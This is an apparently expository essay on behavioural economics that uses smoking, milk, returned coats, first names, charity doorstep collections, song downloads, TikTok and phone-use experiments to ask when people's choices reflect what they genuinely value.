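Suppose each cigarette a smoker has today makes every cigarette tomorrow worth 0.5 more to him and does 9 units of harm. If the price is 2 on both days, his best plan is to smoke 4 today and 10 tomorrow. If he hears this morning that a tax will raise tomorrow's price to 5, his best plan is 2 today and 6 tomorrow. Today's price hasn't changed, but he expects to smoke less tomorrow, so today's cigarettes add less to the value of tomorrow's smoking. A smoker who ignored tomorrow would smoke 8 today in either case.

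Economists can test whether smokers look ahead by checking whether an expected price rise reduces smoking before the price rises. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that Americans' cigarette consumption per head had fallen by 34% eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. They take this as strong evidence against the view that most smokers ignore the future. But people who already disliked their habit might also have quit when they read the report, so the fall does not show that smokers had been content before it.

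The model allows for unhappy addicts, since people often start or resume a habit after a divorce or losing a job. Becker and Murphy argue that these people would be even unhappier without the drug. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. Both, they say, will change once they find a way to make the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term drawbacks by enough. On this reading, Paul's wish to be free of his craving for heroin means only that the drawbacks of quitting are still too large for him relative to the benefits. Frankfurt would have treated the same wish as evidence that the craving was not fully Paul's own. A list of Paul's purchases is compatible with both views.

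### Why milk appeared to be addictive

In 1994, Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy tested the theory on cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985. They found that sales were lower when prices were going to rise the following year, and many later studies had similar results. Such studies usually estimate an equation in which this year's consumption depends on the current price and on consumption last year and next year. Economists infer a habit if last year's consumption has a positive effect, and they infer that people are planning if next year's does too.

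Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the method to milk, eggs and oranges, and all three appeared to be rationally addictive. These foods are unlikely to be addictive, so the method was probably at fault.

Much of the trouble is that consumption changes slowly. Suppose a country's milk drinking depends on how many children it has. If milk drinking is above average one year, it will probably be above average the next year too, by about 90% as much, give or take some random variation. An analyst who predicts each year's consumption from the years before and after will give each of those years a weight of 0.9 / (1 + 0.9²), or about 0.5. Nobody is planning ahead, so next year's figure helps to predict this year's only because the two are similar.

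Researchers try to avoid this danger by using prices to isolate changes in consumption that have an outside cause. Auld and Grootendorst showed with simulated data that this often fails. False signs of addiction were likely if consumption was highly persistent, or if even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand.

Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, proposed a different test, which leaves out next year's consumption and uses next year's price directly. They applied it to the same Canadian data:

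| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of next year's price | Is the price effect statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.88 | −0.14 | Yes |
| Eggs | 0.83 | 0.02 | No |
| Milk | 0.77 | 0.29 | No |
| Oranges | 0.75 | 0.14 | No |

Only cigarettes pass the new test, as most people would expect. Milk fails because its estimated price effect, though twice as large as the one for cigarettes, is much less precise. The data therefore don't show whether milk drinkers plan ahead.

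Even a perfect version of the test would not show whether people value what they consume. A jogger who learned that her running club's fees would double next year might start running less now, for the same reason that Martin smokes less before a tax. She would pass the test for rational addiction, even though she might consider running one of the best things in her life.

### Smokers who would like to smoke less

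Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, doubted the earlier tests for another reason. Smokers can't respond in advance to a price rise they have no way of expecting, and of 160 increases in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, only 8 became law at least a year before they took effect. When Gruber and Köszegi repeated the 1994 analysis with taxes and allowed each state its own trend, they found the reverse of the original result, with higher taxes next year associated with more smoking this year.

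They designed a better test using the gap between when a state passes a tax and when smokers start paying it. To measure smoking, they used birth certificates, which in most states recorded how many cigarettes the mother smoked. There were about four million births a year, enough to follow each state month by month. Mothers smoked less after a tax passed but before it took effect. An announced tax that would raise the price by 10% reduced their smoking by about 1.8%.

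In November 1988, California announced that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then dropped to around 6. People, and perhaps some shops, were stocking up. An analyst who used purchases to measure smoking would have concluded that Californians responded to the coming tax by smoking more.

The birth certificates are good evidence that smokers look ahead, at least among new mothers, who may have unusual reasons to think about the future. But looking ahead is not the same as being content with one's plans. Gruber and Köszegi built a second model in which people plan ahead but are also present-biased. In the two-day example, suppose Martin multiplies everything that happens tomorrow by 0.8:

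| Smoker | Cigarettes today if tomorrow's price is 2 | Cigarettes today if tomorrow's price is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores tomorrow | 8 | 8 |
| Weighs both days equally | 4 | 2 |
| Gives tomorrow a weight of 0.8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Weighs both days equally, but has a weaker habit and suffers less harm | 5 | 3.5 |

The present-biased Martin cuts down before the tax, just as a rational addict would. If asked yesterday, when both days were still in the future, he would have planned to smoke 4 cigarettes today rather than 5. The smoker in the last row is content with 5. For him, each cigarette today adds about 0.41 to the value of each one tomorrow, instead of 0.5, and does about 7.2 units of harm instead of 9. The two men smoke the same amount today, with or without the tax, so nobody could tell from that amount which is which.

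More detailed data might help. According to Gruber and Köszegi, one could in principle measure present bias by comparing how people respond to price changes one month ahead, two months ahead and so on. But their estimate was only 2.3 times its standard error even with all the months between a tax's announcement and its start grouped together, so they could not estimate the response separately for each month. Their data fit both models about equally well.

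The two models imply very different cigarette taxes. If smokers are rational addicts, the tax should cover only the harm they do to other people. Gruber and Köszegi cite an estimate of 33 cents a pack for this, which leaves out second-hand smoke and the long-run costs of low birth weight. If smokers are present-biased, a tax can also reduce the harm they do to themselves. Gruber and Köszegi valued a year at the end of a smoker's life at about $99,000 and assumed that smokers die 6.1 years early, which puts the value of the lost years at $30.45 a pack. Even if smokers undervalue everything beyond the current month by only 10%, the tax that would most benefit them ranged from $0.33 to $2.89 a pack, depending on how strong the habit is and how quickly it fades. Gruber and Köszegi ruled out the lowest figures because smokers had adjusted to past taxes too quickly to fit them, and settled on at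 least a dollar, compared with an average tax of 65 cents at the time.

To arrive at that extra dollar, Gruber and Köszegi needed more than the smoking data. They had to assume a degree of present bias and decide whether policy should serve Martin's plans for next month or what he wants tonight. They chose his long-run plans and called the choice a difficult problem. Many people would make the same choice, but Becker and Murphy could accept every figure about smoking and still reject the tax.

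### Coats that customers send back

A customer who buys on impulse sometimes has a second choice, whether to return the item. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, compared returns of cold-weather items with the temperature on the day of the order. They estimated that the probability of a return rose by 3.95 percent if the order day was 30°F colder. For example, if customers would otherwise have returned 100 of every 1,000 coats, they would return about 104.

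Projection bias is the tendency to expect one's future tastes to be too much like one's present ones. Bushong (2025) explains in *Behavioral Economics*, a set of lecture slides, that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. Suppose a coat is worth £120 to a woman in freezing weather and £40 in mild weather, and half the winter will be freezing and half mild. Over the whole winter, the coat is worth an average of £80 to her. If her forecast is always halfway between that average and the coat's value to her that day, she will value it at £100 on a freezing day and order it for £90. If it arrives on a mild day, she will value it at £60 and send it back.

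A cold day might also be a sensible reason to order a coat if it signalled a cold winter. Buchheim and Kolaska could discount this kind of explanation in their study of advance tickets for an outdoor cinema. Sunshine on the day of purchase increased sales, although it barely predicted the weather on the day of the film. They also argued that fear of the film selling out didn't explain the early purchases on fine days.

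Weather is useful in these studies because it varies independently of people's values. The normative assumption is also mild, since hardly anyone thinks the temperature on the day they order a coat should determine which coat they end up owning. But the method works only for large groups. In the example of 1,000 orders, cold weather accounts for about 4 of the 104 returns, and nothing distinguishes those 4 from returns by people whose coats didn't fit.

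The weather can also distort the customer's decision to return the coat. If the same coat had cost £70, it would have been a good buy, since it is worth £80 to her over the winter. But on a mild day she would still value it at £60 and wrongly send it back. A return could also reflect social pressure, as when a man sends back a bright yellow coat because his friends laughed at it. The purchase and the return together show that something changed between them, but an analyst needs other evidence to decide which one to trust.

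### Copying and the popularity of first names

People may follow a fad without feeling any pressure to fit in. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible people can copy each other because they treat what others do as evidence.

Suppose the people in Colin's office decide one after another whether to buy a new doll, which is as likely to be worth the money as not. Each person forms a private impression that is right two times out of three, and sees what earlier colleagues decided but not their impressions. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own impression.

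1. The first colleague likes the doll and buys it.
2. The second also likes it and buys it. If she had disliked it, the evidence would have been balanced, and she would not have bought it. Everyone can therefore work out that both colleagues liked it.
3. Colin comes third, and he dislikes it. He has two favourable impressions and one unfavourable one, so the chance that the doll is worth buying is 2 in 3. He buys it.
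4. The fourth colleague knows that Colin would have bought the doll whatever he thought of it, so his purchase tells her nothing. She is in the same position as he was, and she buys one too.

From then on everyone buys the doll, so a hundred sales contain no more information than the first two. If the doll is a waste of money, the first two colleagues both wrongly like it with probability 1/9 and both rightly dislike it with probability 4/9. If they disagree, the process starts again with the next pair. The office therefore ends up buying the worthless doll one time in five.

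Such a fad can collapse easily because so little information supports it. A single bad review, as reliable as one person's impression, would make the next colleague rely on her own judgement again.

In this example, Colin only wants a doll that is worth having, and he buys one because of a reasonable inference from limited evidence. A colleague who bought the same doll to avoid feeling left out would be responding to social pressure. The two purchases look the same in sales figures. Later experiments with song markets separated some of these influences by controlling what each listener could see of other people's choices.

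First names are convenient for studying fashion because they all cost the same and no company profits from selling them. In *How Adoption Speed Affects the Abandonment of Cultural Tastes* (2009), Jonah Berger and Gaël Le Mens examined more than a century of names in France and the United States. Names that became popular quickly also fell out of use quickly. Expectant parents were more hesitant about names whose popularity had recently risen sharply, and Berger and Le Mens concluded that parents avoid such names because they expect them to be short-lived.

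Other explanations can produce a similar rise and fall. *You Name It* (Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues, 2012) models names as spreading like an infection, with delay and memory. Names in the model rise and fall at matching speeds without extra assumptions such as a dislike of fads. *Network analysis of the social and demographic influences on name choice*, which covers the UK, suggests that some parents choose a name because it is rare, and that the name loses its appeal as it spreads. In one set of records covering two decades, about 4% of names appeared in only one year, such as Abbygael in 2013.

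Parents may instead copy names more or less at random. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* reports that models of random copying can reproduce the mix of common and rare names, but that other processes can produce exactly the same distribution. These models also fail to predict a regularity in how fast names catch on. According to *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, researchers who study only practices that boomed and then faded will overestimate how much changes in popularity matter.

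Berger and Le Mens's survey of parents gives some evidence of their motives, which birth records do not. But even if Berger and Le Mens are right about why names decline, a name's brief popularity does not mean that any parent chose it insincerely. The parents who made a name popular are mostly not the ones who later avoid it, and a couple who named their daughter Abbygael may love the name for the rest of their lives.

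### Why duration is a poor test

How long a preference lasts is some evidence of whether it is a genuine value or a fad. A person who has gone to choir practice every week for thirty years probably cares about singing. But waiting to see what lasts can't reliably separate the two, because many sincere interests are short. A woman may spend one summer learning everything she can about beetles and then feel that she has learned enough. A man may spend three months nursing his dying mother and stop only because she has died.

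Long habits can also be unwanted. Gruber and Köszegi cite 1993 figures showing that 38 million of America's 46 million smokers had tried to quit, and that the average smoker tried about every eight and a half months. More than half of serious attempts failed within a week. Becker and Murphy would say that these smokers were experimenting with ways to make quitting less painful. Gruber and Köszegi accept that this is possible but find it implausible that people would take so long to learn how hard quitting is.

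Teenagers' predictions are harder to explain as experiments. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue. The heavy smokers' later purchases would therefore show almost nothing about which ones had wanted to stop.

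The way a habit ends doesn't show whether it was an addiction either. In Becker and Murphy's model, the strongest addictions end all at once, because smoking even a little sustains the desire for more. A smoker's daily purchases might therefore stop after twenty years as suddenly as Colin's doll purchases did. In Dragone and Raggi's results, cigarette consumption carries over from one year to the next only slightly more than egg consumption does (0.88 compared with 0.83), although far more people struggle to give up cigarettes than eggs.

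If a developer tried to remove fads from a shopping assistant's data by ignoring any interest that lasted less than a year, the assistant would stop recommending dolls to Colin. But it would also ignore the interest in beetles, and it would keep offering Martin cigarettes.

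## Experiments on social pressure and imitation

Colin's purchase history does not show whether he would have bought dolls in an office where nobody else wanted them. An experimenter could get close to an answer by offering the same dolls at the same price to two randomly chosen groups of office workers and letting only one group see what other people had bought. Suppose 40 out of 100 people buy a doll when they can see earlier sales, and 25 out of 100 buy one when they can't. The groups are alike on average, so the difference of 15 buyers per 100 is the effect of seeing the sales. Other experiments keep the options the same and change who knows about the choice. An employer could offer promotions to a group of lawyers, keeping half of the offers confidential and telling the lawyers' families about the other half.

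Such experiments measure social influence far better than sales records do but, like the study of returned coats, they measure it only for groups. The experimenter can't tell whether Colin is one of the 15 people who copied or one of the 25 who would have bought a doll anyway.

### Public and private preferences

In 1987, the economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. He distinguished a person's private preference from the public preference they express to others. Suppose an accountant hates her firm's new open-plan office but praises it in a meeting because everyone else seems to like it. Keeping quiet would only have been self-censorship, but her praise makes it harder for the next person to complain. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argued that a society can keep a policy that most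 of its members privately dislike, because each sees only the others' public support.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied such a case in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). Husbands in Saudi Arabia typically made the final decision on whether their wives worked. The researchers gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their group agreed.

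The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Each man could either take a gift card worth about $5 or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. A few months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The difference in how many wives had found such a job was too small to distinguish from chance.

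The men might have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, so the team also ran a list experiment. Some people see a list of harmless statements, others see the same list with a sensitive one added, and everyone reports only how many they agree with. If the average rises from 2.0 to 2.8, about 80% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has admitted it. This check also pointed to a large majority in favour of women working.

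Roughly one wife in ten applied for a job only because her husband had learned what other men thought. An economist who looked only at the wives' job applications might have missed this and concluded that nearly all of the wives preferred to stay at home.

### Giving to a collector at the door

*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) distinguished people who like to give from people who would rather not but give because they dislike saying no. Collectors visited more than 7,000 households near Chicago and asked for money for either a local children's hospital or a research centre in another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob with the time of the visit, and some flyers included a box to tick to decline it.

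People who know when a charity collector will call have a reason to be home if they enjoy giving, and to be out if they give only to avoid refusing. In a door-to-door fundraising experiment, a flyer announcing the visit reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25%. When the flyer included a box that households could check to decline the visit, giving fell by 28 to 42%, and most of the fall was in gifts under $10.

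Using these results and a companion experiment with paid surveys, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that the discomfort of saying no was equivalent to losing $3.80 for the in-state charity and $1.40 for the other. Suppose two neighbours each give $5 to the in-state charity. The first gets $7 worth of satisfaction from helping, so she gains $2. The second gets only $2 worth, so giving leaves him $3 worse off, but refusing would have left him $3.80 worse off. The charity's records would show two identical donations, even though only the second neighbour would have ticked the opt-out box if both had found a flyer with one.

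On average, the campaigns left the people they approached worse off. The researchers suggested that charities could let households opt out (Oxford University Press, 2012). They expected similar results for other high-pressure appeals, such as charity banquets and telephone campaigns, but less so for letters.

### The same songs in separate markets

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested imitation in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download them free. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds" and showed them how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

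The charts in the eight worlds diverged, whereas they would have been similar if download counts had made no difference. The gap between hits and flops was also wider than among visitors who saw no counts. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among those visitors, but first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so appeal still mattered, and the counts had the most effect on the many songs in between.

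In a later experiment with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts showed some visitors an inverted popularity chart, which made the least popular songs look like the most popular. Most songs kept their false position for a while, though a few of the best climbed back towards the top. Visitors who saw the inverted chart also downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because they had followed it to songs they didn't like.

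Visitors did not know each other and nobody saw what they chose, so fear of disapproval is an unlikely explanation. Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the original data in 2012 and concluded that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. This imitation resembles the cascade in Colin's office, where people treat others' choices as information. A listener's downloads may therefore be a fair guide to her taste among the songs she has heard, but may not show which of the others she would have liked.

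### Leaving alone and leaving together

People can also feel pressure to do something just because they would miss out if they didn't. Bursztyn, who co-wrote the Saudi study, examined this with a different team. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they valued TikTok, Instagram or, for comparison, navigation apps. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2025. The social media users answered questions in three steps:

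1. They said how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else carried on.
2. They gave a price again, this time supposing that the researchers had also asked every participating student at their university to deactivate.
3. They chose whether all the participating students, themselves included, should deactivate or carry on. A student who wanted everyone to stop then said how much money they would give up to bring it about. A student who didn't said how much they would need to accept it.

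The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would generate a random offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if it was higher than a price they had accepted. Someone who would leave for $50 but asked for $80 could miss an offer of $60.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these averages for users:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
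|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when other students are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

Students can consistently demand $55 to give up TikTok and offer $24 to get rid of it, because the first figure is for quitting alone and the second is for everyone on campus quitting. Priya, a hypothetical student, gives answers that match the TikTok averages. If a month in which nobody on campus uses TikTok is worth $0 to her, a month in which everyone uses it, including her, is worth −$24, because she would pay $24 to have the first instead. She would need another $55 to be the only one who leaves, so a month in which everyone else uses it without her is worth −$79.

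| Four weeks in which | Value to Priya |
|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$24 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$79 |

On her own, Priya can choose only between the last two rows, so she keeps using the app. Her viewing history correctly shows that she prefers using TikTok to leaving by herself, but not that she would rather have the first row, because she has never been able to choose it.

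The same arithmetic shows how a platform could become harder to leave without becoming better. Suppose it hides more content from people without accounts, raising the cost to Priya of being the only one outside from $79 to $99. She would then demand $75 to leave, although she enjoys the app no more than before. Bursztyn and colleagues note that TikTok already hides comments on videos from people without an account, and that X blocks full threads. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* describes research that similarly concludes that platforms can keep users without addicting them, as long as leaving is worse than staying.

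Priya could try to persuade her friends to leave with her, but the second step of the experiment suggests that such a pact would be fragile because each member would be tempted to go back. The average TikTok user still wanted $39 to stay away even when other students were also supposed to be leaving.

People who did not use the platforms were even more in favor of a shutdown, with 83% willing to pay something to remove TikTok from their campus for four weeks and 56% willing to pay to remove Instagram. By contrast, students on average wanted everyone to keep navigation apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. The social media results are therefore unlikely to come from a general dislike of technology or from the wording of the questions.

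The team also asked users who would prefer a world without their platform why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common answer, given by 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. About a third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction, so the experiment did not fully separate social pressure from other motives. Fear of missing out is also a poor way to identify who feels trapped. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked Instagram users how they would feel if they alone had to leave, 38% of those who wanted a world without Instagram expressed this fear, as did 40% of those who were glad it existed.

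A separate survey of 500 American adults found hints of the same pattern for luxury goods. Of the people who had bought themselves something from a brand such as Gucci or Rolex, 44% said they would prefer a world without any such brands. These answers were hypothetical, but they suggest that some people who follow a fashion would be relieved if it ended for everyone.

### How far the evidence for a trap goes

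The students chose a four-week break on their own campus, which is a much smaller change than a world without TikTok. The difference may matter, because 60% of TikTok users wanted the campus break, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without the app. Some of them may have wanted just a temporary break that other students took too. For Instagram, more preferred a world without the platform (57%) than wanted the break (46%).

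The stakes in the third step were also uncertain, because the campus-wide deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Instagram participants put the chance of that at about 45%. A registry entry by Bursztyn (2025) describes the designs as "hypothetical-valuation" surveys, though the researchers did plan to select some students at random for real deactivation. Participants who thought the campus-wide deactivation was more likely favoured it more, so doubts about it probably did not create the result. Students also knew that the researchers would pay everyone else for leaving, which gave a generous student a reason to choose a shutdown. But students wanted to keep navigation apps even though the same payments applied.

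The dollar amounts are less reliable than the direction of the choices. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) reports a national survey in which the median Facebook user would pay only $5 a month to use Facebook but would demand $99 to stop. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, as with the coffee mugs, but this gap is unusually large. Sunstein suspects that some people gave low figures in protest at the idea of paying for something that had been free. Priya's $55 may therefore be too high. But this problem can't explain why most TikTok users favoured a shared break, because the opening question in the third step offered them no money either way.

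When the researchers asked users to rank three outcomes, 35% of TikTok users preferred being the only one to leave the platform over everyone leaving or nobody leaving. Yet only 7% had been willing to leave alone without payment. The researchers think self-control problems explain part of this gap. People may also weigh different considerations when they rank imaginary outcomes than when they turn down real money.

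The sample may overstate how many people feel trapped. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to provide the account details needed to take part. Among Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those in the main sample. The results also may not apply to older adults, who may worry less about missing out. By May 2026, members of the team had written several follow-ups citing *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, but no work citing it had a title that described a replication. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organizes time away from social media for groups.

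*Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 19,923 American users and found that they valued access to Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X at between $78 and $101 a month per platform. The paper concludes that social media generates significant value. But participants priced leaving a platform by themselves while others stayed, as in the first step of the student experiment, so we would expect a high figure whether users love the platform or feel stuck on it.

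Experiments in which individuals leave a social media platform have a related limitation. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, compared people who left a platform for the six weeks before the 2020 American election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook, enough to move a person from the median to about the 52nd percentile, and by 0.041 for Instagram. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) explains why such trials may miss part of the harm. If Alice leaves but her friends still do most of their socializing online, she may feel left out, and her mood will not show how she would feel if they had all left.

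A proposed American ban on TikTok let researchers compare the two situations. BFI's *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, describes a January 2025 survey of 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27. The researchers asked how much money each person would have to be paid to give up YouTube, Instagram or Snapchat if TikTok carried on as normal, if that person alone had to leave TikTok, or if the ban removed everyone. In the full paper, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report that people valued the other apps substantially more under a ban than when only they left TikTok. This supports the idea that what people want from an app depends on where everyone else is. It also suggests that if TikTok disappeared from Priya's campus, some of the pressure to keep up might move to Instagram.

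The evidence makes it likely that many students use platforms they would be happy to see their whole campus give up for a while. It is much less certain how many people elsewhere feel the same, and whether they would want the change to be permanent.

### Whether private choices are more genuine

The men in the Saudi experiment who learned the true figure may have cared just as much about other men's opinions as before, but they now had the facts right. Their later choices deserve more trust for the same reason that Bernheim discards Norma's choice of the wrong box of fruit, which rested on a factual mistake. This judgment doesn't depend on whether a man's reputation ought to matter to him. The experiment therefore doesn't support the conclusion that people's private choices show what they really value while their public choices show only pressure.

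The charity experiment is harder to interpret. Refusing the in-state charity cost people more than twice as much as refusing the other one, whereas the awkwardness of disappointing a stranger should have been about the same for both. People may have expected the collector or their neighbours to think worse of them for refusing a local cause. But some may have felt that they ought to help sick children nearby, in which case part of the $3.80 came from a value. A woman who ticked the box might therefore have been avoiding either unfair pressure or a duty that she accepts.

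Being watched can help people act on their values. Suppose a man carries his rubbish home from a crowded beach but leaves it behind on an empty one. An experiment would correctly find that other people influence him, but he may still sincerely believe that everyone should take their rubbish home, and be too lazy to do it when he is alone.

Priya may stay on TikTok because she cares about her friends, and want everyone to leave because she thinks the app is a poor way for them to spend time together. Both preferences could express the same value, and she isn't hiding either of them. In an earlier experiment, people felt better after a month without Facebook, but the median participant still wanted about $86 to stay away for another month. Sunstein similarly suggests that they may have thought keeping up with friends and politics was worth a little extra anxiety.

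Private preferences can also result from earlier pressure. Kuran argued that when people hide their objections to a custom, the next generation may never hear them and may come to support the custom sincerely. An anonymous survey would then find no gap between public and private opinion.

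## Experiments on self-control

Priya could not get what she most wanted from TikTok unless other students left it too. Tom scrolls through a feed on seven evenings out of ten. If he plans each morning to phone a friend but changes his mind once the phone is in his hand, he may be in conflict only with himself. Experimenters look for such conflicts by offering people a commitment device, which is a way to restrict their own later choices. Examples include an app that locks the feed after half an hour and a contract under which a smoker loses money if he smokes.

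If Tom pays for a lock on the feed, he does not wholly endorse the scrolling it would prevent, just as the diner who avoids the restaurant that also serves hamburgers does not wholly endorse eating them. Offering people such a lock can therefore separate groups that look the same in purchase records. Gruber and Köszegi's data on smoking fitted both contented smokers who plan ahead and smokers who wish they smoked less, but a contented smoker would never pay to make his own future cigarettes more expensive.

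Researchers also pay people to use something less for a few weeks, and keep tracking their use after the payments stop. If people still use it less, part of their earlier use was probably habit.

### Limits and payments for phone use

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) used both designs. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in spring 2020. Participants installed an app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded what was on their screens every five seconds. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day in total. At the start, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and nearly all the others said they used them too much.

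A random 60% of participants could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could lift a limit the moment it became annoying. Some participants could get extra time on the same day, in most cases after a wait of 2 to 20 minutes, and others could not. Participants received no money for setting limits, but in the last three weeks of the twelve-week experiment, 78% still had limits tight enough to have cut into their original use. Access to the limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, though roughly half of that time went to other apps on the same phone.

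Separately, a random quarter of participants could earn a $50 bonus for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, which works out at $2.50 for each hour they gave up. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks before it began.

| Three-week period | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before the payments | −5 minutes |
| During the payments | −56 minutes |
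| Just after the payments ended | −19 minutes |
| The three weeks after that | −12 minutes |

The last two rows suggest that these apps are habit-forming. Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately and, like Martin before the cigarette tax, had a reason to cut down early. But their early response was only about 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for fully forward-looking people.

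Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on the six apps. They get there in four steps:

1. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. The researchers assume that the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else, so temptation directly adds 24.3 minutes.
2. From the bonus, they estimate that an extra minute of daily use in one three-week period adds 0.34 minutes in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, or about 0.49 minutes altogether.
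3. Those added minutes strengthen the habit in turn. In the long run, temptation therefore adds 24.3 / (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day.
4. Those 48 minutes are 31% of 153.

Step 1 probably makes the figure too low, since people could often get around their limits. But about half of the 31% comes from steps 2 and 3, which nobody observed directly, so a cautious reader might treat 16% as the measured share and 31% as a projection. If habits worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly. The model also assumes that demand changes in a straight line with price, and leaves out how one person's use affects other people's.

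The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched the screen time they said was ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the limits would have had a smaller effect, and only 5% of their sample had already been using an app to limit screen time. Brookings' *Digital addiction*, a policy brief from June 2026, attributes about a third of social media use to self-control problems, but it draws on the same 2020 experiment, so it isn't independent evidence.

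Unlike most experiments on social pressure, this one gives some information about individuals, because each person chose their own limits. From those limits, the researchers estimate that temptation adds less than 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Two people who each view for two hours a day could therefore differ greatly in how much of that time is due to temptation.

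### Paying to stay sober and betting on quitting

Phone limits cost participants nothing, so a sceptic could say that people accepted them without much thought. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, made commitment expensive. He studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who earned about 300 rupees ($5) a day and typically drank every day. For three weeks they visited an office each evening and took a breath test. After trying the arrangement for three days, a random third of the drivers could choose between a sobriety incentive, which paid 120 rupees if they arrived sober and 60 if they did not, and a flat payment that ignored the test. They faced this choice at three levels of flat payment:

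| Flat payment | Cost of choosing the incentive on a sober day | Cost on any other day |
|---|---|---|
| 90 rupees | None (a gain of 30) | 30 rupees |
| 120 rupees | None | 60 rupees |
| 150 rupees | 30 rupees | 90 rupees |

A driver who expected to be sober most evenings might prefer the incentive to 90 rupees just for the money. That explanation fails for the other two rows, where about half of the drivers turned down a flat 120 rupees and about a third turned down 150. Those who refused 150 gave up at least a tenth of their daily income even if they arrived sober every time, which Becker and Murphy's rational addict would never do.

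It is less clear what the drivers wanted instead. The incentives made them 13 percentage points more likely to arrive sober, but they drank almost as much over the whole day, because most of those who responded drank later. They also saved over 50% more at the office than drivers who received similar payments without conditions. Perhaps they wanted sober working days and got them. But many had told the surveyors that they wanted to drink less, and if that was their aim, they paid for incentives that did not do what they hoped.

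In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a contract in which smokers risked their own savings. A bank in the Philippines offered 781 smokers an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. They then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the savings of those who passed and gave the savings of those who failed to charity. Only 11% of the smokers signed up. They deposited 550 pesos ($11) on average, about a fifth of a month's income, and 66% of them failed the test.

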